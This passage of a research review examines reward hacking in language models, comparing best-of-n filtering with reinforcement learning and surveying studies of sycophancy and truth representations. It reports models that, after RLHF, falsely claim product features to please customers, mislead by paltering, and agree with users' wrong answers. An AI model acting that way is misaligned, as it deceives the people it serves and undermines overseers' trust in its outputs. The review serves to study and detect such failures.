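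In davidad's version of the argument, though, the gold model is itself a proxy. It stands in for the quick rater whose approval he distrusted, so a bad answer that it scores highly counts as good. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that the gold and proxy models may share errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

Two policies with the same average score can differ in average quality even without a change of mechanism. Suppose that, in the base model, answers scoring 0, 1 and 2 have average qualities of 0, 1 and 0.5. A policy that always scores 1 has an average quality of 1. A policy that scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half has the same average score but an average quality of only 0.25. Both policies could result purely from reweighting the base model's answers.

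A better test would compare the quality of answers to the same prompt with the same score, before and after training. Filtering leaves the average quality of these answers unchanged, and so does ideal training with a KL penalty. If average quality falls after training, the model has found a way to score well that depends less on being right. If it rises, training has improved the answers in a way the score doesn't measure. Gao and colleagues compared averages over whole policies, so the early gap is only suggestive evidence of a changed mechanism.

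A KL penalty may not remove the difference between training and filtering. In a separate set of runs, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same divergence, as intended, but the gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve. The penalty's effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend heavily on their training settings, and the later experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues did find a benefit from penalties over unpenalised training.

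### How much can more preference data help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used the same design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons used to train each proxy from 600 to 300,000, because Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from one fixed language model.

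Their theory puts two ceilings on how much the true reward can improve. If σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence, and M the number of comparisons, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first ceiling applies even to someone who knows the true reward exactly. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the theory assumes that developers learn nothing about any others. The best they can do is choose the best relevant response among those they have compared. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

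The rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues found can then be read as a mismatch between the two ceilings. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow in line with log(pM). A smaller divergence wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors.

In the experiments, the highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M without the square root explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the comparisons contained noise. The evidence is therefore strong that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker for the exact formula. The theory's assumption about unseen responses also describes neural reward models poorly, because they are useful only if they generalise to new answers.

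Aouad and colleagues found almost the same pattern with a second method, *exponential tilting*, which weights each of the 8,192 answers by exp(r/β). This applies the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy to samples from the base model. They trained reward models but no policy, so their experiment shows that two ways of reweighting the same answers behave alike. It doesn't update Gao and colleagues' comparison between filtering and actual reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues list policy training as future work.

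### The price of filtering harder

The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so once n is large, each additional nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. An OpenAI post on measuring Goodhart's law reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats, and more than a billion to reach 20.

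The formula is exact only when no two answers have the same score, so Wahi (2026) treats it as an upper bound in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. For example, if a model gives one high-scoring answer 20% of the time and one low-scoring answer 80% of the time, the divergence for best-of-4 is about 0.36 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

We can also calculate how many samples filtering needs from how rare a high score is. If a fraction p of the base model's answers reach some score, the chance that at least one of n samples reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 50% chance takes about 0.69/p samples. If scores are normally distributed, that means about 22,000 samples for a score four standard deviations above average and 2.4 million for five. Training can make such scores common, and the trained model then needs only one sample per answer.

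At small budgets, filtering can still compete with training. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning. But the comparison did not match the two methods on divergence or proxy score, and OpenAI suggests that best-of-64 may have done better partly because it could visit many more websites. The result is evidence that filtering can be worth the extra compute, but it provides little evidence about whether training harmed true quality.

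Wahi points out that a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. If 1% of a model's answers exploit the reward model, a policy that produces only those answers has a divergence of just log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. If those answers scored highest, best-of-1,000 would return one of them almost every time.

### Why more samples can make answers worse

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so we can predict its results from a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the base model's answers at rank u, where 0 is the lowest-scoring answer and 1 the highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the formula

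V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, integrating from 0 to 1

where V(n) is the average quality of the answer that best-of-n returns. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. With 64 samples, the returned answer comes from the top 1% of the ranking almost half the time.

This makes it possible for a reward model to rank nearly all answers sensibly and still fail. Suppose 40% of the answers in the lower half of the ranking are correct, 70% of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and only 10% of those in the top 1%. Accuracy rises from 54% with one sample to 66% with five, then falls to 42% with 64 and 15% with 256. An average over all answers would hardly reveal the defect, because the base model's accuracy would be only 0.6 points higher if 70% of the top 1% were correct.

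Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q does. If quality rises with rank all the way to the top, drawing more samples never lowers V(n).

Whether it does depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, as it did in Kwa and colleagues' analysis of filtering. Gui and colleagues add a case between light and heavy tails. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and have a quality of 1, the rest have a quality of 0, and the score is quality plus an independent error from a Laplace distribution of scale 1. A bad answer needs an error one point larger to match a good answer's score, and at high scores the larger error is always e times less likely. The share of good answers therefore levels off at e/(1 + e), or about 73%, as the score rises. With normally distributed errors it would approach 100%, and with heavy-tailed errors it would fall back to 50%.

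The result can be even worse if the proxy's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest scores then come mostly from bad answers, so filtering hard enough does worse than picking an answer at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. This happened in one simulation by Gui and colleagues, with a proxy whose rank accuracy was 0.83.

Such failures were much less common in real reward models. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, they were rare and all involved code generation. But the data had only 32 answers per prompt, too few to rule out a defect confined to the top 0.1% of answers. Such a defect has little effect until there are close to 1,000 answers to choose from.

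In a more controlled experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. When one of the models received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 samples. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had fallen 6 percentage points by 256. The clear drop disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept the usual format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format seems a more likely cause than the missing information.

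Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to directly prevent failures on unfamiliar inputs. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the base model. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so subtracting a multiple of the prediction error from the score penalises answers that the reward model may not be able to judge.

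Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per problem from a model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples, both in per cent. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and BBH-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| What the selection uses | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
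| Score minus prediction error | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Penalising unusual answers helped on all three, but on two of them, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer worked best. Part of the improvement therefore comes from relying less on a poor reward model, and the penalty might help less with a better one. Gui and colleagues used different reward models and a different language model, and found no clear decline on GSM8K with up to 256 samples.

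*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* supplied the mathematics that Gui and colleagues build on, but takes a different approach to preventing reward hacking. Its HedgeTune algorithm searches for the selection strength at which true reward peaks and selects no more strongly than that. The paper also introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, a form of filtering that randomises the number of samples and closely approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy.

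Not every imperfect proxy makes true reward rise and then fall, although the abstract calls this pattern an inevitable property of a broad class of filtering methods. Wahi notes that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. In Wahi's simple counterexample, a proxy that adds a constant to the true reward gives every output the wrong score but still ranks them perfectly.

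All of these declines happened with the language model's weights frozen, so a fall in quality during reinforcement learning is weak evidence for causal Goodhart unless filtering with the same reward model avoids that fall.

### Removing one bias and getting another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting a reward model by removing one feature from the reward can push the policy towards another, correlated feature. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

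| | No penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

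The runs with no penalty kept the base model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to reward confidence anyway. Training with a length penalty therefore discourages hedging in two ways. That plausibly explains the rise in confidence, but the drop in accuracy could have a simpler cause. Shorter answers leave less room to work out or qualify a fact, so the penalty might have harmed accuracy even if the reward model had not rewarded confidence.

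The control isolates the effect of the penalty but not the effect of changing the weights. Measuring that second effect would require filtering the base model's answers with the same penalised reward until their average reward matched the trained model's, then comparing the two sets of answers for accuracy and confidence. If the base model's short, high-scoring answers are also overconfident and often wrong, filtering would produce the same substitution.

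A second experiment shows that filtering can run into a closely related problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. On answers to many different prompts from AlpacaEval, the method nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length, reducing its average size across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

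However, best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all tended to give higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation between score and length was stronger than before. This can happen if prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive higher scores, because subtracting the overall trend then penalises length too much within each prompt. On GSM8K, the correction erred in the opposite direction and strengthened all four models' tendency to give higher scores to longer answers.

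The effect on quality was mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its starting level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. The correction didn't remove the length bias where it would affect best-of-n, but it didn't consistently make the chosen answers worse either.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that this kind of problem can go undetected by any test on a fixed set of answers, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. They construct four base models for which all such test results are identical. The same correction improves quality in two of them, but in one of these it also shifts another bias. In the third it replaces one bias with another without improving quality, and in the fourth it overcorrects. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to measure the answers that the optimised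 policy gives, including features they weren't trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported in enough detail to do this.

Some substitutions that look likely may not happen. In the training runs, a length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy. It might have been expected to encourage sycophancy because, in 14,375 answers to people who had described a dispute in which other readers thought them at fault, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average.

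### Does training only reweight what the model can already do?

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. Training this way is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The proxy is then very close to true quality, so these experiments provide little evidence about sycophancy or persuasion. They are useful for testing whether training does anything that reweighting the base model's outputs couldn't.

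The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect score. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current RLVR methods don't produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that trained models remain within the limits of their base models. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) summarises these results as showing that trained models do better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes them when both get many attempts.

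Bagirov and colleagues saw the same crossover when they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed.

| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **CodeContests** | | |
| Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| After training | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | |
| Before training | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| After training | 26.8% | 49.3% |

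Training that only reweighted the base model's outputs in the ideal way would not produce the crossover. Ideal reweighting multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. A program that passes every test has the highest possible reward, so this can never make it less likely. The chance of success on every problem would stay the same or rise, and so would pass@k for every k.

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 21% and its average pass@128 is 96%. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a reweighting that raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% multiplies the odds of success on both problems by 2.25. The success rate on the second problem rises to 4.4%, and average pass@128 rises to nearly 100%. If training instead raises the success rate on the first problem to 60%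 but lowers it on the second to 0.1%, average pass@1 improves to 30%, while average pass@128 drops to 56%.

The crossover is therefore evidence that training did something other than ideal reweighting, and made some correct answers rarer. Unlike Gao and colleagues' comparison, this conclusion doesn't depend on matching the amount of optimisation, because no amount of ideal reweighting lowers pass@k. But it assumes that the checks used in training and testing agree, and that the reweighting would carry over to new problems. The drops in Bagirov and colleagues' table are also only 2.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

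Their explanation is a loss of diversity. After training, the model's outputs had much lower entropy, meaning it concentrated on fewer answers, and correct solutions that had been unlikely became almost unreachable. This failure differs from causal Goodhart, since the reward was nearly the right one. The two could still have a similar origin, because in both cases an update that raises the average score can also change other outputs that depend on the same weights.

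A more extreme result came from rewarding the model only when its program passed every test. Pass@1 on CodeContests fell from 21.1% to 9.2%, and pass@128 fell to 22.7%. This reward almost exactly matched the quality the researchers wanted, so a large gap between proxy and true quality can't explain the failure. Someone who saw only the fall in quality might easily assume there was such a gap. Bagirov and colleagues note that rewards of this kind are sparse and hard to learn from.

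Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability because it gives credit for lucky guesses. If a model correctly guesses a short numerical answer 1% of the time, its pass@128 on that problem is 72%, even if none of its reasoning is sound. Training that replaces guesses with a consistent but sometimes mistaken method could therefore lower pass@k without reducing the model's real skill. This is less of a problem for code, because a program is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck.

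These results also do not establish a permanent limit on training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* restricts its conclusion to current methods, and suggests that these methods may explore too little or need repeated interaction with an environment. Training can also help a model find solutions that the base model could write in principle, but that no realistic amount of filtering would find.

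Bagirov and colleagues show that developers can also train a model for the way they intend to use it. Their method considers every group of k answers from the sampled set and credits each member with the group's best score, rather than rewarding each answer by its own score. If three answers score 0, 0 and 1, and k is 2, the successful answer gets an average credit of 2/3 over the three possible pairs. Each failed answer gets 1/3 because one of its pairs contains the success. This weakens the pressure to abandon alternatives that might succeed on another problem. The method improved the average best score among k answers by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods, so at least part of the lost diversity comes from the training objective, which developers can change.

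## Do models still represent the truth after their answers stop following it?

Worse answers alone don't show which mechanism in the model changed. By Jenner's causal argument, if training strengthens a mechanism for pleasing raters and leaves the one for truth alone, signs of the truth should persist in the model's activations while its answers drift away from the truth. Training might instead damage the model's representation of the truth, in which case the internal signs and the answers would get worse together. Or the pleasing mechanism might act so early that the model never retrieves the true answer.

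Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so it leaves the model's representation of the truth intact. Signs that this representation persists after training can be evidence against the idea that training damaged it, but they can't establish that training made the answers worse than filtering would have.

The earlier evidence was behavioural. Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF can make a model better at misleading the people who evaluate it. That result fits all three possibilities, because an evaluator's acceptance of a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model also represented the right one. Later studies compare answers with facts given to the model, or with signals in its activations.

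### A shopping assistant with the facts in its prompt

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true. In the paper's main experiment, a language model plays a shopping assistant. The customer sees three products with their prices and asks which has some feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's prompt also contains a table of product features that the customer can't see. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or had no entry for it. A second language model then classified what the assistant claimed about that product.

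The researchers tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b made each kind of claim.

| Feature in the product table | Claimed present | Uncertain | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No entry | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

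Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. It claimed an absent feature 18.8% of the time before RLHF and 70.9% of the time afterwards.

To summarise the link between facts and claims, Liang and colleagues use Cramér's V, which for a table of this size is

V = √( χ² / 2N )

Here N is the number of scenarios, and χ² measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the claims were unrelated to the facts. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the facts fully determine the claims. For Llama-3-8b, V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The facts still had some effect. RLHF multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the table had no entry, but by about 16 when it listed the feature as absent.

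More than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, well above the share before RLHF, but customers were no better off. RLHF increased the use of all four misleading styles that the researchers measured, including *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, the trained model recommended the cheapest vacuum cleaner to a customer who needed a particular filter, praised the vacuum's other qualities, and didn't mention that the table listed no filter type for it. In a regression on customers' decisions, paltering was nearly twice as harmful after RLHF as before.

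### What did the trained model believe?

Liang and colleagues estimate a model's belief by asking it a separate multiple-choice question. The model must answer 1 if the product has the feature and 2 if it doesn't, and the probability it gives to "1" counts as its belief, p. Their Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and the model's claims, with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Suppose a model gives p = 0.9 for half of the products and p = 0.1 for the rest. If it claims the feature only for the first half, r is 1 and the index is 0. If its beliefs stay the same but it also claims the feature for 70% of the second half, r drops to 0.42 and the index rises to 0.58. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would score 0 as well, because the index measures indifference and a consistent liar isn't indifferent.

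RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The frequency of claims rose most where the model's estimated belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it, which is the pattern we would expect from Jenner's argument.

However, the multiple-choice answer is itself an output of the trained model. RLHF rewarded replies to customers, not single digits, so it may have changed the replies and left the digits mostly unchanged. An accurate digit would show that the trained model can still look up a feature when the question comes in another format, but not that it does so while writing a sales reply. When the table has no entry, neither digit is correct, and p is only a guess. Liang and colleagues warn that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. A more direct check on their conclusion would compare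 the digits with the product table before and after RLHF, in the scenarios where the table has an entry.

### Could filtering have done the same?

Suppose we leave Llama-3-8b as it was before RLHF, draw eight replies for each scenario, and return one that claims the feature whenever there is one. If every scenario in a row of the table has the same chance of a positive claim, the filtered rates are

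no entry: 1 − 0.791⁸ ≈ 85%

absent: 1 − 0.882⁸ ≈ 63%

The rates after RLHF were 84.5% and 67.9%. If the remaining replies keep their original proportions, V falls to about 0.32, which is most of the way to 0.269. The base model's beliefs haven't changed.

This calculation probably overstates what filtering would do. If the base model nearly always makes a positive claim in some scenarios and almost never does in others, drawing more samples has less effect. A real satisfaction score would also depend on more than the claim. But the calculation shows that the link between facts and claims can weaken, even greatly, without a change in mechanism. Liang and colleagues didn't compare the trained model's replies with filtered replies at the same average satisfaction score, which would be needed to tell whether the mechanism changed.

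### A direction for truth

Activations are a more direct source of evidence than answers to a second question. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had gone through *post-training*, the stages of fine-tuning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Their prompts contained four simple statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a fifth for the model to label, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." At one layer, they recorded the activations h at the last token of the prompt and computed

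t = (average h over true statements) − (average h over false statements)

They call t the truthfulness direction. To classify a new statement, a probe multiplies the statement's activations by the matching entries of t, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true.

The researchers computed the direction t from five datasets and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. When applied to the fully post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's direction classified statements with 81% to 99% accuracy. Its accuracy was at most 2.3 percentage points below that of the post-trained model's own direction, and was sometimes higher.

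A probe can read information that later computation ignores, as the network that finds the larger of two numbers illustrated. Du and colleagues therefore also steered the models, adding t to the activations for false statements and subtracting it for true ones. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely confident switch to the opposite label), steering the post-trained model scored between 0.66 and 0.90 with the base model's direction and between 0.62 and 0.88 with its own.

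The same method can detect representations that post-training does change. Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's version only cut them to 95%. This makes the stability of the truthfulness direction more informative, because it shows that the method doesn't find similarity everywhere.

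Patching gave a more mixed result for stored facts. Patches affected the answer in almost the same places in the base and post-trained models. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones.

These experiments support only half of the prediction. They show that a truth signal survived post-training, but they used plain factual statements with nobody to please, so they don't show that the signal survives when the answers stop following it. The last token of the prompt also comes just before the model outputs TRUE or FALSE, so t may partly represent the label the model is about to give. Steering along such a direction would flip the label too.

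### Some training changes the representation

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied cases in which a model asserts something false in character. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin might say that a luminous ether fills space and carries light, as people of his time believed. The researchers wrote such false statements for 15 historical characters and trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

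They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they made the model assert the false claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. In the other, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
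| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training goes further than imitating answers by starting from a short description of a character's voice and worldview, training the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then fine-tuning the model on the character's descriptions of itself. The preference stage uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Emergent misalignment* is the broad misbehaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because its probe score is for different falsehoods: statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them.

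Fine-tuning on in-character answers fits the predicted pattern well, since the model said what the character would say but the probe's results barely changed. The other two kinds of training fit it less well. After character training, the model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often. None of these models learned from raters' approval, so the results don't establish what RLHF does to a truth representation, but they do show that we can't assume fine-tuning will leave that representation unchanged.

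Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model treats it as true. The scores partly support this. The characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning in character, but nearly all of that score was present before fine-tuning, perhaps because outdated science sounds more plausible than an arbitrary falsehood. However, learning to speak as Darwin should make Darwin's beliefs much more likely as text, so the scores would probably have risen by more than 0.05 if the probes tracked only likelihood. The scores were also modestly related to behaviour. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average, compared with 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

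A weak signal can also come from a limitation of the probe. When the researchers applied a probe trained on plain text to the same kinds of statement in a chat format, it worked well in a late layer of Llama but was no better than chance in some middle layers.

### Is the right answer overridden or never retrieved?

Sycophancy is a better test case than role-play because the model gives the right answer when the user states no opinion but a wrong one when the user does. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and the lowest rate was 46.6%. One of them, Pythia, had no training on human preferences, so a model can agree with users this often without such training.

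Some of this agreement may come from models repeating an answer in the prompt. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. But "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe" in all seven models, which repetition alone wouldn't explain.

To find where in the model the preference for the user's answer appears, Wang and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the results for prompts with and without a user's opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19. When the prompt contained an opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, although the paper's title suggests that the model first settles on the truth and then abandons it.

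Wang and colleagues also reduced or induced sycophancy by copying activations between the two kinds of run at layer 32 in Llama, the last layer before the output. Patching there is close to replacing the finished answer, so the result can't show where the sycophancy began.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, located it more precisely with a control. They chose questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong option. For the control, they removed the user's suggestion and swapped the labels of two options, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. The model's answer changed from D to B in both cases, but in the control it changed because B was now correct.

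They then copied activations at the last token from the original run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. In the control run, this restored the original letter only from layer 17 onwards, so the model retrieves its answer there. In the run with an opinion, it began to do so at around layer 12, so the user's opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

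Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to particular *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. A group of early heads carried the user's answer, while later heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give, right or wrong. Switching off a few of the early heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

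The model gave the right answers again without the opinion heads, so its knowledge and its means of retrieving it were both intact. But the opinion redirected the retrieval, so the right answer may never have reached the position from which the model replies, rather than reaching it and being overridden. Someone who looked for a truth signal only at that position might find none and wrongly conclude that the model had lost the knowledge.

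Chen and colleagues found that when the user pushes back without suggesting an alternative, as in "Are you sure?", a separate set of heads suppresses the model's original answer and promotes a new one. This mechanism is much closer to an override.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found another division, between two kinds of sycophancy, in one of two models. They trained one probe to detect when a model gave in to a user about a fact, and another to detect when it dropped a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, where guessing gives 0.5. In Gemma-3-12B, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.87 on each other's task. In Llama-3.1-8B, they scored only 0.61 and 0.70, although both scored above 0.9 on their own task. A probe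 that finds one kind of sycophancy in a model could therefore miss another. The probes read activations at the end of the reply, so they may partly have detected the words the model had already written.

### Signals of error before and after training

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the same model before and after training, using attention heads that respond to false claims. Neither of the studies that traced answers through layers made this comparison. Pandey measured how much each head's output differed between true and false statements, and then between prompts in which a user stated a right or a wrong opinion. Many of the heads whose output differed most were the same in both cases, with an overlap of 40% to 87% across twelve models.

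Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. These heads thus helped the model resist a wrong opinion, whereas Chen and colleagues' early heads helped spread one. The two results are compatible because a model can detect that something is wrong with a user's claim without retrieving the right answer.

Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. I am more cautious, because switching off the same heads barely changed Gemma's accuracy on isolated statements, which was 69% before and 70% after. If these heads were the model's only means of detecting falsehoods, that accuracy should have dropped. Either other components can also detect falsehoods, or these heads mostly affect how the model responds to a false claim. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false question, so that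 result provides little evidence either way.

In two pairs of released models, further training changed sycophancy substantially but left the shared heads largely intact. From Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap between the two sets of top heads fell only from 79% to 71%. From Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, which was trained with DPO, sycophancy became 3.6 times as common, but the correlation between the heads' importance in the two tasks hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.848.

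Pandey also used DPO to train two models against sycophancy, which fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. A probe trained on right and wrong user opinions still separated true statements from false ones about as well as before. Results were similar in control versions trained on neutral pairs of answers, so there is no sign that training against sycophancy had its own effect on the signal.

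Of these cases, Zephyr is the closest to Jenner's prediction, because preference training moved its answers further from the truth while the heads that respond to false claims kept similar roles. But similar roles don't guarantee an equally accurate signal. It would be most useful to measure that signal on the questions where Mistral resisted the user and Zephyr agrees. If the signal still indicated that the user's claim was false, that would be good evidence that training had changed the model's response to false claims but not its detection of them. Pandey didn't compare the trained models with filtering either.

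## Can editing a model's mechanisms by hand break or restore the link?

If training has strengthened a mechanism that raises the proxy reward without improving the answers, developers could try to block it by hand. They can change the model's activations while it writes, change them during training, or change the proxy reward so that the mechanism no longer raises it. Whether this helps depends on if the edit changes something that affects both the reward and quality, or something that affects only the reward.

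In the earlier example, where the score is X = 0.6Y + 0.8N, Y is an answer's quality and N is everything else that raises the score. A good repair changes N without changing Y. Nobody can read Y and N directly from a real network, so researchers have to measure quality separately from the score, before and after the edit.

Edits can break the link. When Pandey switched off the heads in Gemma-2-2B that respond to false claims, the model agreed with wrong opinions far more often, although its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed. Showing that an edit has restored the link is harder, because the sycophancy rate that researchers usually try to lower is itself a proxy.

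### Steering against sycophancy

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines the sycophancy rate as the share of a model's initially correct answers that become wrong after the user challenges them. A model can score a perfect 0% by never changing an answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then, when challenged, abandons 6 of those answers but corrects 20 of its mistakes. Its sycophancy rate is 10%, and the accuracy of its second answers is 74%. If steering stops it from ever changing an answer, the sycophancy rate falls to 0%, but second-answer accuracy falls to 60%. The paper also uses second-answer accuracy, which would show this drop.

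In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested for a similar side effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of 25 topics, the user stated opposite positions in separate conversations, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Buchan computed a steering direction at layer 8 by taking the average activations before the model disagreed and subtracting the average before it agreed. Adding twice this direction during generation should make the model less agreeable.

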